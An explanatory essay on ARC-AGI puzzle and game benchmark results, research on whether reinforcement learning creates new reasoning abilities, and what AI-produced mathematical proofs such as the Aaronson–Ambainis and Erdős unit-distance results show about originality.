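The coloured square extends diagonally to the opposite corner, so the answer is 0 0 7 / 0 7 0 / 7 0 0. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes one in which the solver has to draw a line between single blue squares and turn every rectangle it crosses blue. The tasks rely only on ideas that Chollet considers basic to human thought, such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside.

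ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version, but its tasks need several steps or rules that interact. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on a task from the first version and 300 seconds on one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click a square, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The foundation set up its own games studio and made 135 games, 110 of them private. It kept a game only if at least two out of ten members of the public finished it on the first attempt.

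| Version | People | Best AI around launch | Best AI later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% on average | 0% for GPT-3; about 20% for the best competition entry (2020) | 96% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | About 60% on average; at least two people solved every task | Under 5% | 91.25% (competition winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 100% by definition | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 81.2% in the standard setup (Claude Fable 5.2); 100% in OpenAI's own (GPT-6.2 Astra), both December 2026 |

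The percentages are not fully comparable because they come from different sets of tasks, some public and some private. The 100% for people on ARC-AGI-3 represents the speed of a good typical player among those who finished each level, not the score of an average person. A game could qualify even if eight of its ten testers gave up.

### How the puzzle scores rose

The program that won the first competition, in 2020, searched through enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, such as "rotate" or "fill", until it found one that reproduced the examples. It got about 20% of the private tasks right, and search remained the usual approach for three years. Language models did worse. GPT-4o, released in 2024, got 5%, although models had become vastly larger over the previous four years. Chollet took this as evidence that scaling up the same training wouldn't produce the ability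 to handle new tasks.

In 2024 competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training. Before answering a task, their program makes extra practice examples from those provided, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours. It then trains the network on these examples, using backpropagation to adjust the weights. The network therefore learns a little for each task, which ordinary language models don't do.

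That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's cost limit. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%, at an estimated $4,500 per task. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice tasks. Even so, Chollet, in a statement Willison quotes, called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase". A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 per task.

The winning team of 2025 combined test-time training with many artificial practice tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that their model, with 4 billion weights, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a task. Other entrants used no web text. ARC Prize gave its top paper award that year to a network with about 7 million weights that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another prize-winning system trained only on the puzzle it was solving and still scored 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1. Systems this small can't contain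 much knowledge, so at least some ARC tasks can be solved by learning on the spot.

By late 2026 the leading entries were closer to ordinary programming. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on an open Chinese language model small enough to run offline on four graphics chips. Several copies of the model write programs to transform the grids and test them on the examples, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) had called this cycle of trying, checking and revising a "refinement loop" and expected it to push AI reasoning further, but wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

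### Scores on the games

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs, in keeping with Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. For each completed level, the score is roughly:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model that takes 20 actions where the human standard is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

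These rules make the early scores lower than a simple count of completed levels would. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, and a level finished at that limit earns only 4%. A model that finished just the first level of every game at that pace would score 0.27%. So the 0.5% at launch probably represents a few easy levels completed slowly. New models that spring did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

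Then the scores rose quickly.

| Model | Date of score | Standard setup | Company's own setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Part of the increase comes from squaring. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had both finished every level at a steady pace, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% would mean efficiency went from 28% to 79% of the human standard, less than a threefold improvement.

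The two columns differ in what the model can keep from one move to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes after each move. The companies' setups also keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it gets too long. OpenAI found in July that this change alone tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. With it, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup.

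The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the standard 62.7% as the result the benchmark supports. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.) Using the standard figure is sensible for comparing companies, because everyone gets the same conditions. The higher figure, from a run in which the model retained its reasoning, is arguably fairer for a comparison with people, since a human player remembers why they made the last move. Retaining the reasoning also gives the model no information about the games.

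Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three public ARC-AGI-3 games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so the ability hadn't carried over. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan their moves. They reached 99%, but on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones and which anyone can practice on.

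GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being told to. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers can cite its use of symbols in support of their view, although a neural network produced those symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that OpenAI's system builds the symbolic models he had long recommended, but added that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

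Astra was still much more expensive than human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers $115–140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, or roughly $20 per solved game.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it general intelligence

The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said at launch that a perfect score would not prove this, and after Astra's results it declined to claim that AGI had been achieved. ARC-AGI-3's games are small and predictable, and each has a definite way to win, whereas real life has few of these properties. The Next Web quotes Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

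According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and he now expects general intelligence sooner than he previously forecast.

The foundation replaces each test as soon as a machine passes it, and critics could object to this. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges the practice and describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target by definition. Replacing the tests is reasonable as long as each version tests an ability that the previous one left out, but it means that no single ARC score could show that the gap has closed. Faisal reports that the next version, due in early 2027, is meant to test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

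### Practice or better generalisation

Companies could have raised these scores by training on similar problems, without making their models any better at unfamiliar ones. For the puzzles, there is good evidence that such training played a large part. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning included the facts that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC uses this colour code, but there was nothing about ARC or colours in the prompt. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a company could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The private tasks would still be new, but nearly every one would closely resemble a puzzle in the training data.

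Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition. That is higher than the previous year's winning score on the private tasks. The model is too small to have much general ability, so a system can get at least a third of these puzzles right with a narrow skill.

Practice explains less of the performance on the games. The private games use different mechanics from the public ones by design, and the player has to discover the hidden rules by experiment. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56% in the competition, which used games that were new even to the leading companies' models. Frieder's system, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, was not trained on the test games and learned about each one only by recording which guesses had worked. This is generalisation to new rules by any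 ordinary standard, though an engineer had designed the whole procedure for this particular benchmark.

The speed of the rise doesn't settle how general the ability is. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet's view that rapid improvement would be real progress. But in a February post, quoted in a forum thread with comments by intenex and others, he predicted that scores would "go up fast" if the big companies targeted the test as they had ARC-AGI-2. The rise fits both statements, and the companies haven't published enough about their training for anyone to tell which applies.

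Training on enough different problems can produce a method that works on new ones, as Lake and Baroni showed with 100,000 grammars, but only up to some distance from the training problems. The best measure of that distance is how models do on a new format before companies can prepare for it. They did badly every time, scoring 0% on the first version, under 5% on the second and 0.5% on the third, although the third score understated their ability because of the missing memory. But the failures now end sooner. AI took five years to pass 75% on the first version and less than a year on the second, and GPT-6 Astra got almost everything right on the third within six months.

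## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Most of the leading models that did well on ARC-AGI are reasoning models, and they owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of training as central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The training may build methods that the model didn't have before, or it may only make the model choose good methods from pretraining more often.

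### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. It can solve the problem, but so unreliably that someone who saw a single attempt would conclude that it can't.

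A model can improve at k = 1 and still get worse at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and the model starts with a 1% chance of solving each. Training raises its chance on A to 80%, but the model stops generating the approach that solves B.

| | Chance on A | Chance on B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

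The untrained model overtakes the trained one at 69 attempts. For anyone who needs one good answer, the trained model is still far better.

### Yue's crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested open models of 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them when allowed tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-weight model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

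Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model's reasoning ability sets the limit for the trained model's. As further evidence, they reported that the original model assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger one beat its own original model at every k they tested.

One objection is that large-k scores count lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, a 32-billion-weight model scored higher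 after reinforcement learning than before it at every k up to 1,024.

Guessing probably inflated some of the mathematics scores, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the original model had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues' result depends on the judgements of another language model, with eight billion weights, which they spot-checked by hand.

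### A few decisions in each answer

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at where in an answer the improvement comes from. They had a four-billion-weight Qwen model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained version's choice wherever the two models' first choices of token differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Making the original model start with the word "Alright", as the trained one usually did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

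| Share of AIME problems solved | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Original with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The result fits the view that training brings out existing abilities, since the original model wrote 96% of each answer. But a single token can redirect everything after it, and the borrowed tokens nearly doubled the length of the solutions. Their timing also mattered, and knowing when to stop and check is arguably a skill in itself. When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait", a word the trained model often writes before checking its work, pass@1 fell from 10% to 4.5%.

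### Longer training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues, many of them at Nvidia, suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that it solved problems that the original model had failed to solve even after many attempts.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, retested the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash?*, allowing thousands of attempts at most of the problems. Of 3,404 questions, the later ProRL model and the model it was trained from both solved 2,388. Only the ProRL model solved another 48, and only the original solved another 175. On one hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead at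 every number of attempts tested.

The exact counts are a little uncertain. A model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average has only a 63% chance of solving it in any given set of 8,192 attempts, so some questions would be counted differently in a repeat. But if gains and losses were really equal, chance alone would be unlikely to produce 48 gains and 175 losses. The original model had also already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

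### Chaining known functions

With ordinary mathematics problems, nobody can be sure what pretraining included. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by inventing names for 25 operations on strings of letters. If func_3 removes vowels and func_8 reverses the order, then func_8(func_3("planet")) is "tnlp". A Llama model with eight billion weights first learned each operation separately. It then practised pairs of operations, and its only feedback was whether the final string was right. The test used operations that had not appeared in the pairs.

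After reinforcement learning on pairs of operations, the model solved about 30% of three-operation problems, up from 5% or less, and about 15% of four-operation problems, up from about 1%. Reinforcement learning on single operations gave almost no improvement on three-operation problems. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the pairs never got it above 2.6% on them either. On five-operation problems, the trained model's lead over the original model grew from 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024, the opposite of Yue's pattern.

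The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew basic Countdown arithmetic improved from about 17% to 35% on three-number problems after practising chaining only on strings. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the curves cross in other experiments because the original models could already solve most of the test problems, which left little new to learn.

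*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a detailed controlled experiment. The researchers trained a transformer from scratch to shorten strings by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

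Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules, so they could see how the model did this. It first became more reliable at single steps. Later it began merging steps, turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused these shortcuts, though no example had contained one. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, and the model learned to simplify "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, although training had never required this. It applied the step correctly in seven of the nine circuits that needed it.

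This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure instead of just selecting an existing one. However, the space limit was part of the reason the pretrained model could not solve the hardest problems, and with more room it might have solved some of them. Each shortcut also compresses a series of steps the model could already carry out.

### The first success

In one sense, reinforcement learning can't add abilities, because, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, standard training can't produce an output that had zero probability at the start. But softmax gives every token some probability, so a language model could in principle write any text, including a proof it has no realistic chance of finding. In practice, a correct solution has to turn up during training, because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails.

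*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this limit with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit. Applying both in that order turns 12345 into 53451. Small models that had learned different amounts then received the same reinforcement learning on chains of two to four operations. The table gives their pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning.

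| Learned beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| Both, and 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% |
| Both, and 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% |

Qwen could perform both operations perfectly, but this did not help because it never combined them correctly. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma did equally badly on the test problems, but Qu found that it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes seem to have been enough for it to start improving.

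This may explain why the results of other experiments differ from Yuan's. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended chains from two parts to as many as five, but only if the model had first seen some two-part examples. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills seldom combined them, and usually scored near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. In *Composition-RL* (2026), by contrast, training on pairs of linked problems raised a four-billion-weight model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

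A first success isn't always enough either. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed a model that already has every skill it needs and must learn which to use at each step. Training makes a choice more frequent if

chance of success with the choice ÷ chance of success without it > 1

One example has two steps and two methods. Using method A for both steps always works, using method B for both works on half the problems, and mixing them always fails. If the model picks A with probability p at each step, choosing A first succeeds with probability p and choosing B first succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, which are equal at p = 1/3. A model that starts at p = 0.4 learns to use A and reaches a perfect score, while one that starts at p = 0.3 shifts towards B and stays at 50%, even though it had often used A for both steps.

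Barzilai and colleagues also show that the training needed grows at most with the square of the number of steps if each correct step clearly improves the odds of success, but can grow exponentially if a partly correct solution does no better than a wrong one. Their theory assumes that training leaves the individual skills unchanged, so it leaves open whether reinforcement learning ever creates new ones.

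### AlphaGo Zero

Game-playing programs show that reinforcement learning doesn't need a pretrained model. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go from random weights, without any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

The rules of Go determine who won every finished game, so scoring is perfect, and a computer can play as many games as its owner will pay for. In self-play, one side wins even when both move at random, so the program can learn from the very first game, and its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. A language model with random weights, by contrast, would write gibberish, and no feasible number of attempts would produce a proof to reward.

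Mathematics and programming come closest to these conditions because answers can be checked automatically. But checking only the final answer is a weaker test than the result of a game, since bad reasoning can lead to the right number, while even a lucky win at Go is a real win. Somebody also has to supply problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, whereas Go players create new positions by playing.

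### The recombination claim

Of the three possible meanings of "only recombines," copying single examples fits these results worst. Yuan's model chained operations that had never appeared together in its training, so it had no stored answer to copy.

The claim that models rearrange stored pieces fits the evidence much better. In the controlled experiments that succeeded, earlier training had supplied the pieces, and Qu's models made no progress when an operation was missing entirely. But the models also learned a way of arranging the pieces that worked on longer chains and, for Yuan's models, in a different game.

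None of these experiments clearly refutes the claim that language models use only known concepts and steps, since even Abdulsalam's shortcuts reduce to rules the model already had. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to recombine, only the rules and the games it generated itself, so the limit doesn't come from reinforcement learning or backpropagation as such. The limit also may not hold for the largest language models. The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion weights, and the leading companies train far larger ones without publishing comparisons of this kind. Mathematical discoveries by those companies' models are a more direct test of the claim.

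## What AI-made discoveries show about originality

Mathematics is a good field to look for originality in, because a proof can settle whether an answer is right and specialists usually, though not always, know whether anybody had it before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published.

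The search was useful because the answers were correct and some were hard to find, but the model had not produced any new solutions. Anyone who relied on the label "open" would have credited it with ten discoveries. Famous conjectures are safer tests of originality than obscure ones because many specialists have spent years looking for a solution and would probably have noticed a published one.

### A formula for gluons

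A month before Weil's post, Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, described how GPT-5 could help an expert, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The model's first idea for a proof was wrong, but Aaronson explained why, and after a few rounds it produced something better. He found the exchange "much like interacting with a grad student or colleague". He thought the model almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good.

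By February 2026 an AI model had supplied the main formula of a physics paper. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and several colleagues were studying gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. They had worked out by hand what happens in a certain kind of collision involving up to six gluons, and the results were long and messy. An OpenAI model simplified them and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, which passed the physicists' checks. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* (2026), the standard expressions grow faster than exponentially as particles are added, whereas the new formula is a short product of simple terms. Strominger was sceptical at first, and Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that he thought ChatGPT's early answers sounded clever but didn't stand up to scrutiny.

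People chose this problem and calculated the cases from which the model guessed the formula. Guessing a general rule from a few cases is pattern recognition. But nobody had noticed this pattern before, so the formula was not in the training data. A system that only recognises patterns can still make a discovery if the pattern is new.

### Points one unit apart

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled an open Erdős problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the human contribution as "a straightforward query to a chatbot" and says this was the first AI proof that a top mathematics journal would probably have published if people had produced it alone.

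In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing gives many such pairs. With a spacing of 1/√5, a point in the middle of the grid has eight neighbours at distance 1, because 1² + 2² = 5 and there are eight ways to go one step along one axis and two along the other. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16 neighbours, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Finer grids give still more, but the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

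The model found arrangements that do. Each point of a square grid corresponds to a number a + b√−1, where a and b are whole numbers. These numbers form the simplest of a large family of number systems that algebraic number theorists study. The model used much more complicated systems from this family, in which far more differences between numbers have a length of exactly 1, and it used a theory from the 1960s to show that suitable systems exist.

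The proof used old number theory, so critics can fairly call it a recombination. But the experts OpenAI consulted called the method "clever" and "elegant". They admired the connection between a question about dots on a page and a distant branch of algebra, which nobody had made work in 80 years of attempts.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Aaronson's own conjecture, proved in November 2026, is a better case because experts have published a detailed account of the proof. The conjecture concerns how often a computer has to read its input. A quantum computer can spread a single read over many bits, which lets it factor large numbers very quickly, but only because the input in that problem has a hidden repeating pattern. Random inputs almost never have a pattern. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could still use exponentially fewer reads on random inputs when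 the question has a yes-or-no answer. They showed that it couldn't if a certain statement about polynomials was true.

The statement is about influence, meaning the change in a polynomial's value when one bit is flipped, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence, gives this example with four bits:

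f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The third bit's influence is 0.01. Flipping the first bit changes the value by 0.2, but only when the second bit is 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. According to the conjecture, a polynomial with values between 0 and 1 always has a bit with a fairly large influence, however many bits there are. How large depends on the polynomial's variance and its degree, which is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the answer is nearly certain. Before this proof, the best general guarantee shrank exponentially with the degree.

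Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), four theorists at MIT and Stanford, explain the argument in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. The argument depends on certificates, which are sets of bits in an input to a yes-or-no function that fix the answer. A fractional certificate instead gives the bits weights, chosen so that any change that reverses the answer touches bits with a total weight of at least 1. Majority voting among three bits is a simple example.

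| Input | Smallest change that reverses the answer | Cheapest weights | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Any two bits | ½, ½, ½ | 1.5 |
| 110 | The first bit or the second bit | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |

Other researchers had already shown that a low-degree polynomial always has cheap fractional certificates. The proof's main new inequality connects them to influence:

largest influence ≥ 4 × (average of 1/cost over "yes" inputs) × (average of 1/cost over "no" inputs)

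Each average covers all inputs, counting those with the other answer as 0. In the majority example, one "yes" input has a value of 1.5 and the other three have a value of 2, so the first average is (1/1.5 + 3/2)/8, or 0.27. The second is the same by symmetry. The inequality therefore guarantees an influence of at least 0.29, and the true figure is 0.5.

Blanc and colleagues identify averaging over inputs as the new ingredient. To apply a result about yes-or-no functions to a polynomial, the proof uses a function that indicates whether the polynomial's value is above some threshold. Inputs with values very close to the threshold have extremely large certificates. If three inputs have certificates of size 2 and a fourth has one of size 1,000, a worst-case bound uses 1/1,000, while the average of 1/size is still about 0.375. An inequality from 2005 already gave a worst-case version, but that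 was not enough for the proof.

The general plan came from people. Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had proposed a similar route in 2023, but it depended on a conjecture that considered the certificates for only one of the two answers. Their conjecture turned out to be false. One counterexample is a function that divides the bits into groups and outputs "yes" if any group is all ones. Every "yes" input has a short certificate, yet no single bit has much influence. The model's inequality avoids this problem because it also counts the "no" inputs, which have long certificates.

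### The step that experts call magical

The hardest part of the proof is matching each "yes" input with another "yes" input that is as close as possible to the first with every bit flipped. A simple procedure goes through the bits in order and flips each one unless that would change the answer to "no". In the majority example, it turns 111 into 011 and leaves the other two bits unchanged, because flipping either one would change the answer.

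However, the proof also requires certain bits to be flipped in every case. The simple procedure can't guarantee this, and a good matching can't always be repaired to do so. The proof therefore uses a determinant, a sum over all possible matchings in which half have a plus sign and half a minus sign, so that many cancel. Any matching that survives the cancellation can be repaired. Blanc and colleagues call the signed sum "the magical step". This part of the proof strengthens a classic result, the Poincaré inequality, and they write that the argument is "entirely different from any proof of the Poincaré inequality that we know". It does, however, generalise the butterfly lemma, which the mathematician David Reimer published in 2000.

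The model used Reimer's lemma deliberately. The research paper (Turturean, 2026), which has the same title as the company's announcement, includes a timeline of the discovery. Copies of a non-public Anthropic model first took the lemma and related inequalities from the literature and set out to find a version for fractional certificates. They proposed the main inequality before they could prove it, then worked back to the statements it needed. They completed the first proof on the third day. It guaranteed an influence of roughly (variance/degree)²², and the model later improved the exponent to 11 and then 7.

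Turturean chose the problem and built the software in which the copies searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, tested them and supervised one another. The models produced the mathematical statements and a first draft of the paper. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the result.

In a comment that PSI published, Blanc and colleagues said that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work", combined "in a rather magical way". Most of the ingredients have a human source, but the main inequality was unknown even for ordinary certificates, so the proof is more than a rearrangement of published results. It is doubtful that the proof contains a new concept. Turturean calls it elementary, and Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. *A short proof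 of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), which appeared the same month, uses the 2005 inequality to finish its argument, which is further evidence that the conjecture could be proved with known tools.

### A strange new code

The best candidate for a new concept is in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from September 2026. In a unique game, every point in a network needs a colour, and every link has a rule that determines the colour at one end from the colour at the other. If all the rules can be satisfied, the problem is easy, because you can pick a colour for one point and follow the links. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that when nearly all the rules can be satisfied, but not all, satisfying even a small fraction of them is as hard as a large class of famously difficult problems.

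Work on this problem relies on codes, which write a short answer in a long, redundant form. The redundancy lets a checker catch an inconsistent answer by reading only a few bits. The standard code, called the long code, stores the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about a value, which takes 1,024 bits if there are ten possible values. A later short code stores the answers to only some of these questions.

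Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, read OpenAI's paper on the night it came out. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her messages to him in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", using a recursive construction. She called the code "some alien craziness", different from both the long code and the short code. She still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

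This is a specialist's judgement that the model invented an object rather than choosing one from the literature, and it counts against the claim that models use only known concepts. But it is a first impression, and a code built by a recursive rule may look less alien once somebody works out what each stage is for. A determined critic could then describe it as known codes nested inside one another.

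Another result is hard to explain as a repetition of expert opinion. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method, and computer scientists have looked for the smallest possible exponent since the 1960s. Many were extremely confident that it was 2, as Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. OpenAI proved in November that it is 9/4. For grids of 1,000 by 1,000, ignoring constant factors, that means about 5.6 million steps instead of 1 million. Aaronson was even more surprised that the AI could prove that the exponent is above 2 at all, because he had not expected this to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

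### Missing credit

Readers can easily overestimate the originality of a proof that doesn't name its sources. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the theory of gluons, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Physicists had used the theory for decades without such a proof. A natural way to construct it is to start with a grid of separate points and shrink the spacing to zero, but quantities in the theory may then grow without limit. The mathematician Tadeusz Bałaban made progress on controlling these quantities in the 1980s. OpenAI's construction builds partly on his work, according to *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026).

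Five physicists and mathematicians formed a committee to examine OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the earlier work the proof rests on is "not properly credited". They also found that the theorem OpenAI first offered for checking was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. People had to establish what the AI had proved and where its ideas came from, because a proof checker cannot determine either.

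The committee's statement doesn't identify a new idea in the Yang–Mills proof, so the proof is much better evidence of what AI can achieve than of its originality. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper cited plenty of earlier work but that the citations were often irrelevant. Readers couldn't use either paper's reference list to tell which parts were new.

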